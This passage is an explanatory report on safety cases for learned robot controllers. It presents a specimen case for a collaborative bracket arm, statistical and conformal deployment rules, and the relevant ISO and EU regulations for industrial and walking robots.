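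The question exposed a gap that a claim might have hidden, but ticking it off on the basis of an assumption defeats the purpose of asking. SAFE-RL suits an early design review because a team can complete it quickly. AMLAS-RL takes longer but gives an assessor much more to examine, including test results that could show the developers' claims are wrong. Neither has yet been shown to reduce accidents, and two of SAFE-RL's three users were among its authors.

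### A safety case for the bracket arm

The example below shows what a complete safety case for the bracket arm might contain. The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, and most of the other figures are invented. The main claim is that the arm, running version 14 of its policy through version 3 of its filter, causes at most one minor injury in 20,000 hours, and that its protective stop fails dangerously at most once in a million hours.

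Each hazard has its own limit:

| Hazard | Limit | Evidence that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits the head or face | No contact | One contact, in a trial or in use |
| Arm hits a free hand | 0.25 m/s and 280 N | One higher reading |
| Gripper traps a hand | 140 N, for at most half a second | One higher or longer reading, or a worker who needs help to get free |
| Bracket's edge presses into a hand | 190 N/cm² | One higher reading on pressure-sensitive film |
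| Bracket falls off the bench | One in 10,000 handovers | Four or more in 10,000 handovers |

The rest of the case explains why the manufacturer expects the arm to stay within these limits:

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | One trained adult within reach, normal factory lighting, brackets up to 2 kg | Logs of a second person within reach, poor light or a heavier part |
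| Filter proof | The arm can stop in time from every permitted state | A permitted state from which it can't |
| Assumption about braking | The arm reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² or more | A stop from 1.5 m/s that takes more than 71 cm |
| Assumption about the worker | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | One faster approach |
| Assumption about the cameras | They locate the worker to within 5 cm | One larger error, measured with a motion-capture system |
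| Fault injection | The arm stops after every fault that testers introduce | One fault after which it keeps moving |
| Simulation | At most one contact above the limits in ten million handovers | A higher rate, or blows to a real dummy that are harder than the simulator predicted |
| Trials with people | Workers don't reach into the arm's path before it slows | One worker who does |
| Staged release | The arms meet every limit at each stage before the manufacturer installs more | A breach at any stage |
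| Monitoring | The arms log every contact and every filter intervention | An injury in the first-aid book that is missing from the logs |
| Stop conditions | All arms stop after any contact with a head, or three minor injuries in 10,000 hours | An arm that keeps running after either |
| Re-approval | No retrained policy runs until an assessor has approved it | An unapproved version number on the factory floor |

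These items differ greatly in strength. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and does not count a high success rate as direct evidence of safety. Of the items here, only the filter proof is formal, and it depends on assumptions that the manufacturer can measure but not prove.

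The assumption about the worker's speed is the hardest to support. Suppose the manufacturer records 10,000 approaches to the bench and sees none faster than 1.6 m/s. By the rule of three, up to three approaches in 10,000 could be faster. If workers approach the arm 60 times a shift, that could mean one fast approach every 56 shifts. More recording would tighten the bound slowly. The manufacturer would do better to put the bench where nobody has room to run at it, and then test whether volunteers can exceed the limit when they try.

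Fault injection can provide evidence much faster than waiting for faults to occur in operation. Suppose a camera freezes once in 1,000 hours of use. If testers freeze it deliberately 1,000 times and the arm stops every time, the arm could still fail to stop in up to 0.3% of freezes. That would mean three dangerous failures in a million hours, above the limit of one. After 3,000 successful tests, the upper bound falls to one in a million hours. At one test a minute, this takes about 50 hours, whereas reaching the same bound from operating records alone would take three million hours.

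The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often cameras freeze and on simulating those freezes realistically. A camera that keeps sending the same picture with a fresh time stamp is harder to detect than one that sends a blank image. Camera freezes alone would also use up the whole allowance, so the manufacturer needs more tests if other faults can disable the protective stop.

In the trials with people, 60 workers might take foam brackets from the arm for two weeks. The researchers would check whether the workers begin to reach for the bracket earlier over that time, as people may when they come to trust the arm. Even if none of the 60 reaches into the arm's path too soon, up to about 5% of the workforce might still do so, and the filter therefore has to protect people who reach early.

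The first stage of the release provides little statistical evidence. Running 20 arms for three months gives 10,000 hours, and even if nobody is injured, that rules out only rates above one injury in about 3,300 hours. This stage can still reveal mistaken assumptions before the release expands to 500 arms. The threshold of three injuries in 10,000 hours has to balance false alarms against delay. If arms caused injuries at exactly the tolerable rate, they would reach the threshold in about 1.4% of 10,000-hour periods.

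The filter proof covers any policy, so it still holds after retraining as long as nobody changes the filter, brakes or cameras. The results of the simulations and contact tests no longer apply, because they depend on the movements the policy produces. The results of the trials with people no longer apply either, since workers may respond differently to new movements, and their response could break the filter's assumption about approach speed.

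The injury record also has to start again after each retraining, and 20 robot arms would need 18 months to collect 60,000 injury-free hours. A small manufacturer that retrains every month will never have an adequate record for the version it is running. It could retrain less often or restrict each new policy to motions that an assessor has already approved.

### A statistical rule for deployment

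People make the final decision in the specimen case. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would automate part of that decision by deploying the trained policy, rejecting it, or abstaining. When the rule abstains, a conventional controller runs the machine.

The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which states how often the machine will meet various levels of sensor noise, delay and other stress. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from that distribution. A search program then stress-tests the policy in simulation, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, particularly those that are likely under the contract. A neural network called the certifier uses the results to give the policy a danger score $\hat p$ between 0 and 1.

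The certifier may be wrong, so Jang and colleagues measure its errors on $n$ other policies that they have already labelled as unsafe ($y=1$) or safe ($y=0$). For each, they calculate how far the score understated the danger:

$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p).$$

The method sorts these errors and takes $q$, the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest. With $n=500$ and $\alpha=0.10$, $q$ is the 451st smallest error. The method deploys a new policy if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p > 0.05$, and abstains otherwise.

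If the new policy comes from the same process as the other 500, its error exceeds $q$ with probability at most 10%. An unsafe policy that passes the test must have $\hat p \le 0.05 - q$, so its error is at least $0.95 + q$, which is more than $q$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{deploy and unsafe}) \le 0.10.$$

This is a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that it holds for 500 policies and not only as the number grows towards infinity.

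The bound covers all policies that enter the process, including those that the rule rejects. Out of 1,000 policies, it allows 100 to be both unsafe and deployed. If the rule deploys only 200, half of those could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. If fewer than 50 of the 500 labelled policies are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the rule adds no safety margin, because deploying every policy would already meet the bound.

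The guarantee also requires the new policy and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A developer who trains 50 policies and submits the one with the best score breaks this condition. The labels must come from scenarios not used in the search or to train the certifier, and the certifier must stay fixed. The contract must match real conditions, and the simulator must be accurate.

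Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. Of the policies it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a firm decision on 88.6% of policies. The unsafe share rose to 7.2% when real conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

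The published test involved no people, and "unsafe" had a mild meaning. The paper mill's safety limits were on the weight and moisture of the paper. Accepting a policy that fails in 5% of scenarios would be far too lenient for a robot arm beside a worker. Stricter thresholds would need many more labelled policies, and the test already used about 700 separately trained ones. The fallback controller also needs a safety case. A conventional controller similar to Jang and colleagues' fallback scored 11.2% on the same measure of unsafe deployment, worse than the learned policies that passed.

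The three-way decision could still be useful for the bracket arm because it makes keeping the previous policy a respectable alternative to approving a doubtful one. Jang and colleagues present it as an extra check that should not replace certification in fields such as aviation and medicine.

### What the rules require

The main standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition took nearly eight years to prepare, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition states functional safety requirements that the old one only implied, and it adds cybersecurity. In its introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) stresses that engineers can validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot alone. A factory that buys an arm sold as safe around people must therefore assess it with the gripper, brackets and bench it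 will use there.

The standard also assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults, so compliance would not show that the same arm was safe in a children's ward. Part 1 has no chapter on learned controllers. This omission matters much more if the safety argument depends on the learned policy than if an ordinary safety filter keeps people safe whatever the policy does.

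Carmakers have more specific guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It covers AI in safety-related road-vehicle systems and supplements the industry's existing safety standards. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the AI component, justify their data and tests, write an assurance argument and monitor the component after release. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal crash-rate target, so developers still have to defend their own.

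#### Self-evolving safety functions in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is compulsory from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must arrange an outside assessment of any system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. This probably would not cover the policy that chooses the bracket arm's handover movements, because the filter provides the protection for people, but it might well cover a learned network that locates the worker's hand for the filter.

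It is unclear whether a network that stopped learning before it left the factory is "self-evolving". The preamble to the EU regulation exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions. Intertek (2025) argues that even a frozen network counts because its behaviour evolved during training. This reading stretches the word "evolving", and Intertek, which sells certification, would profit from it. But the preamble justifies outside assessment partly by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data. Freezing a network changes neither, so a cautious manufacturer would arrange the assessment.

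Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a defined task and movement space. They may not change their own safety settings in a dangerous way, even while learning. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep records of safety-related decisions for one year and of safety software versions for five years. An ergonomic requirement is that designers avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. This counts against any safety case that relies on a worker watching a robot arm all day.

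The rules on retraining are looser than those in the specimen case. A manufacturer that plans software updates must cover them in its original risk assessment. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" the manufacturer did not plan must carry out a new conformity assessment. But a change is substantial only if it creates or increases a risk *and* requires new protective measures, such as guards or extra stability. A factory could therefore retrain the arm, make it slightly more dangerous, and argue that it needs no new assessment because it needs no new protective measures.

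The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these duties in July by taking machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers for two years without binding rules on matters such as data quality. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements remain fully in force and that manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime.

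The gap is real, but the transfer is less responsible for it than the objection implies. The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products from August 2027 to August 2028, so keeping machinery in the Act would have protected workers sooner only if lawmakers had also kept the original date.

### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

An emergency stop makes the bracket arm fairly safe because the arm has a fixed base and its brakes can hold it still. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall.

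A rigid robot 1.6 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly along its length, would take about 1.2 seconds to fall to the floor from a lean of five degrees, pivoting at its feet. Its top would land at nearly 7 m/s, more than four times the bracket arm's highest speed. Somebody standing within 1.6 metres may have too little time to notice the fall and get clear. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly, but the direction of its fall would be harder to predict.

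Designers need a different safe state for the walking robot, such as a crouch or a kneel that it can hold without power. Reaching that state takes time, a working battery and a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. If the controller is a trained policy, the emergency stop depends on that policy. Stopping the bracket arm removes its policy from the safety argument, but the walking robot's learned balance policy may itself become a safety function and so need an outside assessment in Europe.

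Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements first. A machine doesn't need one if it would not reduce the risk. But the regulation also requires that a power failure cause no hazard and that machines be stable enough not to fall over. A two-legged robot can hardly meet both requirements literally. If current technology cannot achieve an objective, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible, and a safety case would have to explain how close that is.

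ISO is preparing a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the American trade association A3, told a Korean conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish around May 2028. The draft covers four-legged and wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids. It excludes exoskeletons, robots that people ride, and all use outside industrial workplaces, so it won't settle how a humanoid should stop in a home.

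Until then, the simplest protection in a factory is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. This has the same effect as a fence, and it gives up much of the advantage of a robot that can work beside people.

### Bias and paperwork

Dearstyne and colleagues, citing work co-written by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that traditional safety cases may reinforce bias by affirming their claims. Someone whose job is to argue that the arm is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous results as signs of safety. The document may also be so long that few people read it.

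In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Flaws in its safety case contributed to the disaster. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety case left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that led to the fire.

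Defenders of safety cases recommend independent review. AMLAS-RL gives an example in which the verification team found a weakness with tests that the developers had never seen. But formal independence is not enough. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had supported signing off the work without reading the reports. A reviewer needs time, access to the arm and a fee that doesn't depend on approval. The manufacturer could also plant a few errors in the document and check whether the reviewer finds them.

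Another remedy is to state in advance what would refute each claim, as in the specimen case. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but the author still chooses the tests, and one who wants to pass can name refuting events that those tests are unlikely to produce. It helps if somebody else chooses these refuting events, preferably a person whose job is to argue that the arm is dangerous. The workers who will stand beside the arm may know of hazards that neither of them has considered, such as a colleague who always leans across the bench to talk.

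Indicators tracked after release are the strongest reply because they depend least on the author's judgement. If the specimen case assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, the cameras can report every faster approach before one leads to an injury. A sudden rise in filter interventions can show that a retrained policy behaves differently from the version the assessors tested. These warnings are useless if a manager can ignore them to meet a delivery date. At Uber, the head of operations was also responsible for safety. The safety case for the bracket arm should name someone who is not responsible for output and who must switch the arms off when an indicator crosses its threshold.
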